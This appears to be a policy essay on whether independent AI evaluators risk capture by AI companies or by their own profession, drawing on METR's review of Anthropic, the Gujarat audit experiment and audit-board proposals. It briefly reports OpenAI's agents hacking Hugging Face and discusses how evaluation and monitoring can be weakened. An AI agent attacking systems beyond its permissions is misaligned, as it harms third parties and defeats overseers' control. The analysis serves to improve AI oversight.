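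Having several evaluators, as the letter calls for, also helps, because one organisation may report what another leaves out. Suppose each of three evaluators has a 30 per cent chance of missing or playing down a serious fault. If their mistakes are unrelated, the chance that all three do so is 2.7 per cent (0.3 × 0.3 × 0.3). But if something they share, such as a funder or a belief about which risks matter, leads all three to overlook the fault in one case out of ten, the chance rises to about 12 per cent, and adding more evaluators of the same kind could never bring it below 10. The value of several evaluators therefore depends on how much they differ, which makes Bak-Coleman's map of shared funders relevant even if none of those funders has ever interfered.

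The forum's members do not all think alike. Bak-Coleman treats one of them, the Center for Democracy and Technology, as an exception to his pattern. Three days before the letter, the center published *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* (2026), which warns that a badly designed system could protect AI companies more than people, or overlook the harms that affect people most.

### The terms that companies offer

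The Frontier Model Forum describes a more modest role for outsiders. According to its August 2025 report, third-party assessments "can complement – but do not replace" a developer's own safety work. An assessor might check the developer's tests, try different ones, or supply expertise the developer lacks. Where appropriate, developers bring in assessors at the times and depths they think will produce the most useful results. The report presents this as a description of current practice, not a standard.

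The two forums agree on more than this contrast suggests. The developers' report lists independent judgement, clear methods and technical rigour among the features of a good assessment. It also explains why developers might limit access. To repeat a developer's test, an assessor may need a nearly identical model, every prompt and the scoring rules, which take time to provide and may reveal trade secrets.

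The signatories of the September letter want evaluators to have the same access as senior staff and full editorial control, whereas the developers' approach lets the company decide how much outside assessment is appropriate. The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) criticises AI safety claims for still relying entirely on companies' own tests or on assessors the companies selected.

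So far, companies usually seem to prevail. Dave Kasten of Palisade Research, which studies what AI systems can do, told NPR that outside evaluators often get only 10 to 14 days' notice to test a model before its release. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who signed the letter, said the companies "have all the bargaining power" and can almost dictate terms. Both men want evaluators to have a stronger position, so they are not neutral, but SecureBio had four days with Astra, which is consistent with what they say.

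Embedded evaluation could change this by giving outsiders continuous access. In mid-September 2026 Anthropic announced the first such arrangement, with the consulting firm Accenture. Accenture's evaluators will have access much like that of employees. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said he was interested in doing the same, and the company announced its first phase of embedded assessments in November.

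Bak-Coleman compares embedded evaluators to the resident inspectors at American nuclear plants. The comparison makes the weakness of the present arrangement clearer. Resident inspectors work for the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, and a plant's owner can't replace them, whereas Anthropic chose Accenture and can presumably choose another firm.

### Whether the rules shut out a rival

Accenture also helps Anthropic promote its AI tools to other businesses. Neither company mentioned this possible conflict in its press release about the evaluation work, according to NPR. If that business counts as significant, the conditions in the September letter would rule Accenture out. They would probably also rule out any large accounting firm that sells advice to AI companies. These firms are obvious competitors of the nonprofits in the AI Evaluator Forum, and the letter appeared within days of Anthropic's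 announcement.

There is a strong argument for a rule like this, though it would look protectionist if it had nothing to do with the quality of the work. An evaluator whose employer hopes to sell Anthropic's products has a reason to avoid a damaging finding, as Arthur Andersen did with Enron. The ban would also apply to signatories who run their own companies, if they do other significant business with AI developers.

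The choice of which ties to forbid is more suspicious than the ban itself. The letter rules out other commercial business, which consulting firms have and many nonprofits don't. Nonprofits tend to have other ties, such as free access to models, donors with money in AI and staff who recently worked at the companies. For these, the forum's documents require at most that evaluators disclose the conflict and try to mitigate it. A group that wanted to handicap its rivals might draw the line there, but so might a sincere group that knows from experience that former OpenAI employees can be honest and has no such experience of consultants.

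The forum could answer much of this suspicion by applying equally strict rules to its own members. For example, it could extend the question on employment to cover the previous several years and require evaluators to disclose their main donors' stakes in AI companies. If members resisted these changes but still insisted on the ban on commercial ties, the charge of self-interest would be much stronger.

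It would still be hard to show that the excluded firm was capable. The letter calls for evaluators with "deep relevant technical expertise" but offers no way to measure it. Anka Reuel, who studies AI evaluation at Stanford, told NPR that researchers haven't yet worked out how to evaluate even the simplest form of AI effectively. Until they do, an entry test would risk rewarding familiarity with the methods established evaluators use. The letter doesn't propose such a test, and AEF-1 is voluntary, so neither document currently prevents anyone from working.

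A network of government AI institutes also competes with the forum in writing rules. AISI, the British member, says the network has completed its first guidance on best practice, intended to support third-party evaluators. Legislators can therefore consult people who aren't seeking evaluation work, although the institutes' staff may well have similar training.

### Whether evaluators have softened their findings

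If AI companies controlled their evaluators, the evaluators would probably tone down bad news. METR could have done this when it reviewed part of Anthropic's February 2026 risk report. Anthropic argued that Claude Opus 4.6, or any less capable model, posed a very low risk of causing a catastrophe by automating research and development.

METR (2026) concluded that Anthropic's evidence did not adequately support this claim. Anthropic had relied partly on an internal survey about how people used the model, and METR thought the sample was too small, the questions too coarse and the framing poor. Anthropic had also counted a missing answer as a negative one and overlooked the possibility that AI might greatly speed up AI research before automating it completely.

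METR nevertheless agreed that the risk was very low. It relied on evidence that had appeared since the model's release, including its own tests and the lack of public reports of the model automating any key field. METR wrote that it would probably have disagreed if it had only had Anthropic's evidence.

Anthropic then planned to revise its report, so METR wrote an updated review that accounted for the expected changes. METR published both versions, explained how they differed, and recommended reading the original. A reviewer mainly concerned with pleasing Anthropic could have published only the update.

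This is good evidence that METR can criticise a company it depends on for access, but the criticism had little consequence for Anthropic. METR accepted the conclusion, so Anthropic had no reason to withdraw the model. A harder test would be an evaluator deciding that a valuable model was too dangerous to release. METR's review also depended on what Anthropic was willing to share. According to METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, Anthropic's report relied substantially on non-public evidence, and METR did not examine whether Anthropic was right to leave that evidence out.

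In August 2026 METR also published an investigation of how OpenAI's agents had hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The subject was embarrassing for OpenAI, but the attack was already public. Readers can't tell from published reports what evaluators decided not to investigate or agreed to leave out.

Researchers could look for subtler softening by comparing how evaluators describe different kinds of models. METR has tested Kimi K2 Thinking, a Chinese model that anyone can download, so its developer can't punish METR by withholding access. If evaluators consistently described such models more harshly than Claude or GPT models with similar test results, a likely explanation would be that they depend on developers for access to Claude and GPT. A single organisation's reports might be too few to show this, but the checklists that accompany AEF-1 evaluations could help by recording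 the terms of each evaluation.

### Professional capture or client capture

Carpenter and Moss first require a definite account of the public interest. Bak-Coleman comes close to giving one for staff conflicts, because he can point to the disclosure rules of medical and scientific journals. AEF-1 falls short by that measure. But Carpenter and Moss also require a shift away from the public interest, and before AEF-1 evaluators had no common standard to weaken. Readers of SecureBio's report on Astra know about the four days partly because of the checklist. The standard seems to have improved on the previous situation without going as far as it could have.

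There is also no evidence that anyone worded the question about employment to protect evaluators' recent hires. METR helped write the standard and hired a former OpenAI employee at about the same time, so it stood to gain from a narrow question. But as in the dispute over waterless urinals, benefit alone doesn't establish intent, and METR's willingness to disclose other awkward ties counts against such intent.

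The charge of professional capture is therefore unproven, and the forum has so far had little power to abuse. The case for client capture is stronger in one respect, because companies choose their evaluators, decide how much time they get and can decline to invite them back. Banks had similar influence over rating agencies. There is no evidence that this influence has changed an AI evaluator's finding, but shorter access can have much the same effect without any dishonesty, because an evaluator with four days will find less than one with twenty.

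Evaluators' incentives may change as evaluation becomes compulsory. METR accepts no fee for its risk assessments, so a rule requiring longer evaluations would currently cost it money. Once Illinois's annual audits begin, the same rule could give auditors more work that developers pay for.

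## Conditions and safeguards that limit capture

Whether AI evaluators abuse a guaranteed market will depend a good deal on how governments set it up. Experience in medicine, engineering, accounting and credit rating suggests that six conditions make capture more likely.

| Condition | How it helps capture | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Scarce expertise | Outsiders can't check the experts and have to recruit from among them | KPMG hired a PCAOB employee, who brought details of planned inspections |
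| One recognised certifier | People it rejects have nowhere else to go | Hardly any state recognised a medical school that the AMA's council had rejected |
| Method standards | A committee can exclude a rival without comparing results | California's plumbing code required urinals to flush with water |
| The same people writing and profiting | Members gain from rules that bring them work | Dentists on North Carolina's board ordered other businesses to stop whitening teeth |
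| Costly participation | Those with the most money at stake do most of the drafting | Companies can pay staff to write AI standards for JTC 21, while charities struggle to attend |
| Failures that appear late or never | Nobody can tell lenient work from good work in time | AAA mortgage securities looked safe until borrowers stopped paying |

A profession can meet several of these conditions and still serve the public. The AMA's council had no real competitor, judged schools largely by their methods, and represented doctors who stood to gain from having fewer rivals, yet death rates fell when weak schools closed. The most dangerous condition is probably a long delay before failures appear, because if people could count failures promptly, they would see the effects of the other conditions.

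Another cause of client capture is the client's power to choose and pay its own assessor. Researchers in India tested what happens when clients lose that power.

### The Gujarat experiment

In 1996 a court in the Indian state of Gujarat ordered highly polluting factories to hire private auditors to measure their pollution and report it to the state's pollution control board. The rules included some safeguards. An audit firm could work for a plant for at most three years in a row, and auditors who filed inaccurate reports could lose their certification. But plants paid an average of only about 24,000 rupees for an audit, while a proper audit of a typical textile plant cost about 40,000, so many auditors were presumably not taking all the measurements.

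Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, tested a different system with the board's help. Their sample was 473 plants around Ahmedabad and Surat. For the 2009 and 2010 audits, they put a random half under new rules and left the rest under the old ones.

Under the new rules, the researchers assigned auditors to plants at random, and a central pool paid them a flat 45,000 rupees per audit. Engineering colleges, which never competed for these audits, repeated a random fifth of the readings, usually within a couple of weeks. In the second year, pay also depended on accuracy. The most accurate half of auditors received 52,500 rupees per audit, and the least accurate quarter received 35,000.

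Under the old rules, auditors falsely reported 29 per cent of readings as within the legal limit. For airborne particles, they reported that 93 per cent of plants met the limit, but the colleges found 59 per cent above it. The new rules cut false reports of compliance by about 80 per cent, to roughly one reading in twenty. Some audit firms worked under both sets of rules at the same time and reported more violations under the new ones, so the improvement didn't come simply from using more honest auditors.

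The plants also polluted less, by an average of 0.21 standard deviations, a unit based on how widely readings vary between plants. Part of this difference comes from a few extremely dirty plants under the old rules, and capping the most extreme readings shrinks it to between 0.11 and 0.14. Most of the improvement was in water pollution, and the change in air pollution was too small to distinguish from chance. J-PAL's *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution*, a summary by the authors' research network, describes a 28 per cent cut in "air and water pollutants", which obscures the difference between the two.

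The share of readings within the legal limits rose only from 57 to 60 per cent, an increase that could be due to chance. The dirtiest plants made nearly all the reductions. The board rarely closed plants or cut off their electricity unless they were far above the limit, so those slightly above it had less reason to change. Honest audits seem to have worked mainly where the regulator was likely to act on them.

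Duflo and colleagues introduced the changes as a package and can't say how much each contributed. Reported pollution jumped when the accuracy bonus began, so the bonus probably helped, but they had no randomly chosen group without it. They tentatively put the cost at $1,300 a plant and the benefit at $7,300. They also warn that the results might fade after two years, for example if the colleges began to collude with the auditors.

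Gujarat introduced random assignment and fixed fees across the state in 2015. It still hadn't started independent re-checks in 2019, according to *Using evidence to improve pollution regulation in India* (2019), a report by 3ie, one of the study's funders. A former official said the board had at first adopted only the practicable suggestions. 3ie suggests that a lack of money or staff, or the influence of existing auditors, could explain the delay.

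India's Ministry of Environment, Forest and Climate Change (2025) has since issued national rules that require random assignment. The rules leave audit fees to later guidelines. One clause also refers to audits that a project's owner assigns, so owners may keep some choice.

Leaving out the re-checks matters because the safeguards depend on each other. Suppose an honest report would cost an auditor a client worth $100,000 in future fees. If a fifth of reports are re-checked, an auditor who cares only about money will lie unless getting caught would cost at least $500,000. Random assignment removes the threat of losing the client, so a much smaller penalty would be enough. But without re-checks, a plant could still bribe its assigned auditor with little risk of getting caught.

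### Why AI is harder to re-check

A college could cheaply measure a factory's pollution again, at the same outlet and with the same equipment, and compare the result with the legal limit. Few AI findings can be checked this way. Two honest evaluators may disagree about whether a model is deceptive because they asked it different questions. If a re-check could expose a false report only half the time, the penalty in the example would have to double to $1 million.

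Even a simple repeat test can mislead. Suppose a customer-service agent reveals private data in 3 per cent of attempts. A second evaluator who makes 100 attempts has about a 5 per cent chance of seeing no leak (0.97^100). A thousand attempts would almost certainly reveal the problem, provided the developer had kept the same version of the model. But more attempts wouldn't reveal faults that nobody thought to test for.

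Random assignment would also achieve less with so few companies and evaluators. In Gujarat, between 34 and 42 audit firms worked on the sample each year. A leading AI developer could get to know every qualified evaluator and still decide how much to show the one assigned. Evaluators may also need months to understand a developer's systems. Duflo and colleagues suggest assignments of more than a year where auditors need time to learn about a client.

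The experiment is strong evidence about client capture but not about professional capture, because Gujarat's auditors didn't write the pollution limits. Evaluators who chose their own definition of a safe model could report accurately whether a model meets it, even if the definition is poor.

### What each safeguard prevents and costs

An outcome standard stops a committee from making its own method compulsory, so rivals like Falcon and Hydrolevel can prove that their devices work. But the results need to be measured independently. Manheim, Martin and colleagues (2025), in *The necessity of AI audit standards boards*, warn that a numerical limit encourages companies to get as close to it as they can. In Gujarat, 73 per cent of the particle readings that auditors reported under the old rules fell just below the limit, while the colleges found only 19 per cent in that range. If independent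 measurement would cost too much for every product, the standard could name an accepted method and let rivals prove once that theirs works as well. People outside the committee should judge that proof.

Competition among certifiers makes it harder for one group of professionals to overcharge or exclude people, but it also gives clients more power. Suppose a certificate costs $100,000 to issue, a certifier with no rivals charges $300,000 for it, and a developer that fails the assessment loses $10 million through delay. Competition would bring the fee down to $100,000, but it would also let in a certifier that fails fewer developers.

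| Thousands of dollars, except the failure rate | Fee | Failure rate | Expected cost of delay | Developer's total cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sole certifier | 300 | 10% | 1,000 | 1,300 |
| Strict competitor | 100 | 10% | 1,000 | 1,100 |
| Lenient competitor | 100 | 4% | 400 | 500 |

The lower fee saves the developer $200,000, but choosing the lenient certifier saves another $600,000. The strict certifier couldn't win the work back even by charging nothing. Competition would do less harm if the state assigned certifiers and fixed the fee, as in Gujarat.

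Paid public seats would help people who bear the risks of a product but can't afford to attend meetings. Ten full-time experts at €150,000 each would cost €1.5 million a year, about four times the average annual EU funding for all of ETUC's standards work. Public members achieve little if they are heavily outnumbered, as the one consumer on North Carolina's dental board was. Somebody outside the profession should choose the public members, and those members need their own expert advisers so that they don't have to rely on the professionals whose rules they are judging.

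A required waiting period between evaluating a company and working for it makes a future job less useful as a reward for a lenient report. A waiting period can also stop people from assessing a company they have just left. Tech Policy Press notes that former employees of AI companies often can't sell their shares for some time, so the wait should last at least until they have sold them. Long waits would discourage some scarce experts from becoming evaluators. A narrower rule could bar them from assessing one company while letting them assess others.

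Publishing dissent is a much easier safeguard. S&P's analysts expressed their doubts in e-mails, and Carl Bass objected to Enron's accounting inside Arthur Andersen, but investors read neither in time. If a committee published who opposed a standard and why, officials without technical training could also see that the experts disagreed. The main drawback is that dissenters may lose work or become less frank, so a committee might publish their reasons without their names.

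Expiry dates help remove old rules that a minority can protect, as under IAPMO's two-thirds requirement. If a clause expires after five years unless two-thirds vote to renew it, its supporters, rather than its opponents, need a two-thirds majority. But just over a third of the votes could then end a useful rule, so expiry dates are better suited to clauses that exclude a method or occupation than to basic safety requirements. Frequent reviews also favour companies with full-time standards staff.

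Antitrust liability gives excluded rivals a remedy and makes standards bodies supervise their volunteers, but the remedy often comes too late, as it did for Hydrolevel. Fear of lawsuits may also keep honest experts off committees, as Justice White warned. A state can remove much of the threat of liability by actively supervising its boards. Antitrust law is weakest against client capture, because a lenient standard may harm the public without excluding anyone.

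### Four proposals for AI

Manheim and colleagues want a permanent board to write and update standards for AI audits. They argue that an unchanging standard soon goes out of date, and give the example of ChatGPT, which changed its underlying model and started to handle images within about a year. The board would have auditors examine a developer's training data, management and attitude to safety as well as the finished model. Auditors would report a serious fault even if the developer had repaired it before release, and the public could read any confidentiality agreement the auditors had signed.

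The disclosure rules are the most valuable part of the proposal. A single evaluator who insisted on them might lose access, but if every evaluator had to insist, a developer would gain nothing by switching. The wider audits are harder to judge because they might catch staffing faults that model tests miss, but they would also bring more work to auditors, who would help write the requirement.

Manheim and colleagues concede that a standards board would not by itself solve regulatory capture. They leave its funding and governance to a coalition of companies, auditors, governments and international agencies. Those arrangements would largely determine who controlled the board, as the history of the FASB, one of their models, suggests.

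A pooled assessment fund would come closer to the Gujarat system. In Tech Policy Press, Santeri Koivula and Alejandro Tlaie propose that leading developers each pay 0.05 per cent of their capital spending on general-purpose AI into a common fund. They cite spending of $19 billion to $100 billion per company, so each would pay roughly $10 million to $50 million. An independent nonprofit would run the fund, which would choose and pay the assessors. Assessors would have to move to another company after a set period.

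The fund would stop a developer from rewarding a lenient assessor directly. But if contributions are voluntary, a developer that dislikes the findings can stop paying. A compulsory fee, like the one that supports the PCAOB, would prevent this. Koivula and Tlaie suggest that the Frontier Model Forum provide the initial money, which could let developers influence the fund through its early appointments. The proposal would also benefit from independent re-checks. Gujarat already required auditors to rotate before the experiment, but they still filed false reports.

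A public oversight body for auditors could address a wider range of problems by accrediting auditors, settling disputes over access and punishing retaliation. *Outsider Oversight* (Raji, Xu and colleagues, 2022) compares audit systems in fields such as finance and health and identifies five features that matter: how auditors choose what to examine, their independence, their rights of access and legal protection, their professional standards, and what happens after the audit.

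An oversight body could also stop companies from misusing audits by requiring any company that advertises a result to publish what the audit left out. Clearview AI, a facial recognition company, claimed to be "100% accurate across all demographic groups" based on a civil liberties group's method. The claim did not address legal complaints about where the company had got its pictures of people's faces.

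Accreditation would also give the body power over entry, like the power the AMA's council had over medical schools. This is especially dangerous in AI because journalists, academics and campaigners made many of the most important discoveries about biased systems, as Raji and colleagues point out. Most of them would probably not qualify as professional auditors. The body could use accreditation to decide who gets confidential access without restricting anyone else's right to test a public product and publish the results.

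Direct audits by public institutes such as Britain's AISI would remove the commercial client. An institute would also have fewer subjects to audit than Gujarat's pollution board, which was responsible for about 20,000 plants. If the law gave it access, it could plausibly test every major model from the few leading developers. But public bodies have missed serious faults too. According to Raji and colleagues, NIST regularly tested facial recognition for years without measuring differences between demographic groups. When NIST did measure them, it found that Asian and African American people were up to 100 times more likely than white men to be misidentified.

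Governments would also have to pay for enough experts. A 2022 US bill on automated decisions called for 75 new posts at the FTC. Elected officials can cut an institute's budget or change its priorities, as the SEC has done with the PCAOB. A mixed system would be less vulnerable, with private evaluators doing most of the work and a public institute repeating a random sample of it. The institute would need far fewer staff than if it tested everything, and evaluators wouldn't know which of their findings it would check.

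### California's scheme, condition by condition

California's voluntary scheme for verification organisations is a useful case because it takes effect in January 2027 and the state still has to settle many of the details.

Expertise is scarce, so the state agency in charge will probably ask some evaluators for advice and then receive applications from them. Those evaluators could then both write the standards and profit from them. The agency could reduce the danger by letting applicants explain technical choices to the working groups but not vote on recommendations.

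The law lets the agency approve several certifying organisations. This would make it harder for professionals to keep others out, but developers could choose the most lenient certifier unless the agency assigned certifiers at random. Even with random assignment, developers could stay out of the scheme.

Whether California relies on method standards depends on how the agency interprets the requirement for credible methods. A list of approved tests would favour the organisations that already run them. The agency could instead test applicants with planted faults and approve any method that found enough of them. This exercise would still favour people who look for the kinds of fault the agency thought of planting, so system-safety engineers and algorithmic auditors, as well as model evaluators, should help design it.

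Joining the working groups that write standards will be costly for anyone without an employer who benefits from the standards. The state could pay consumer groups and independent researchers to join, and it could publish each member's clients and funders.

Late failures will be the hardest condition to change. The agency could require developers to keep a copy of every certified model and have a public laboratory repeat some of the tests. It could also compare certificates with smaller incidents, such as data leaks, which happen often enough to tally.
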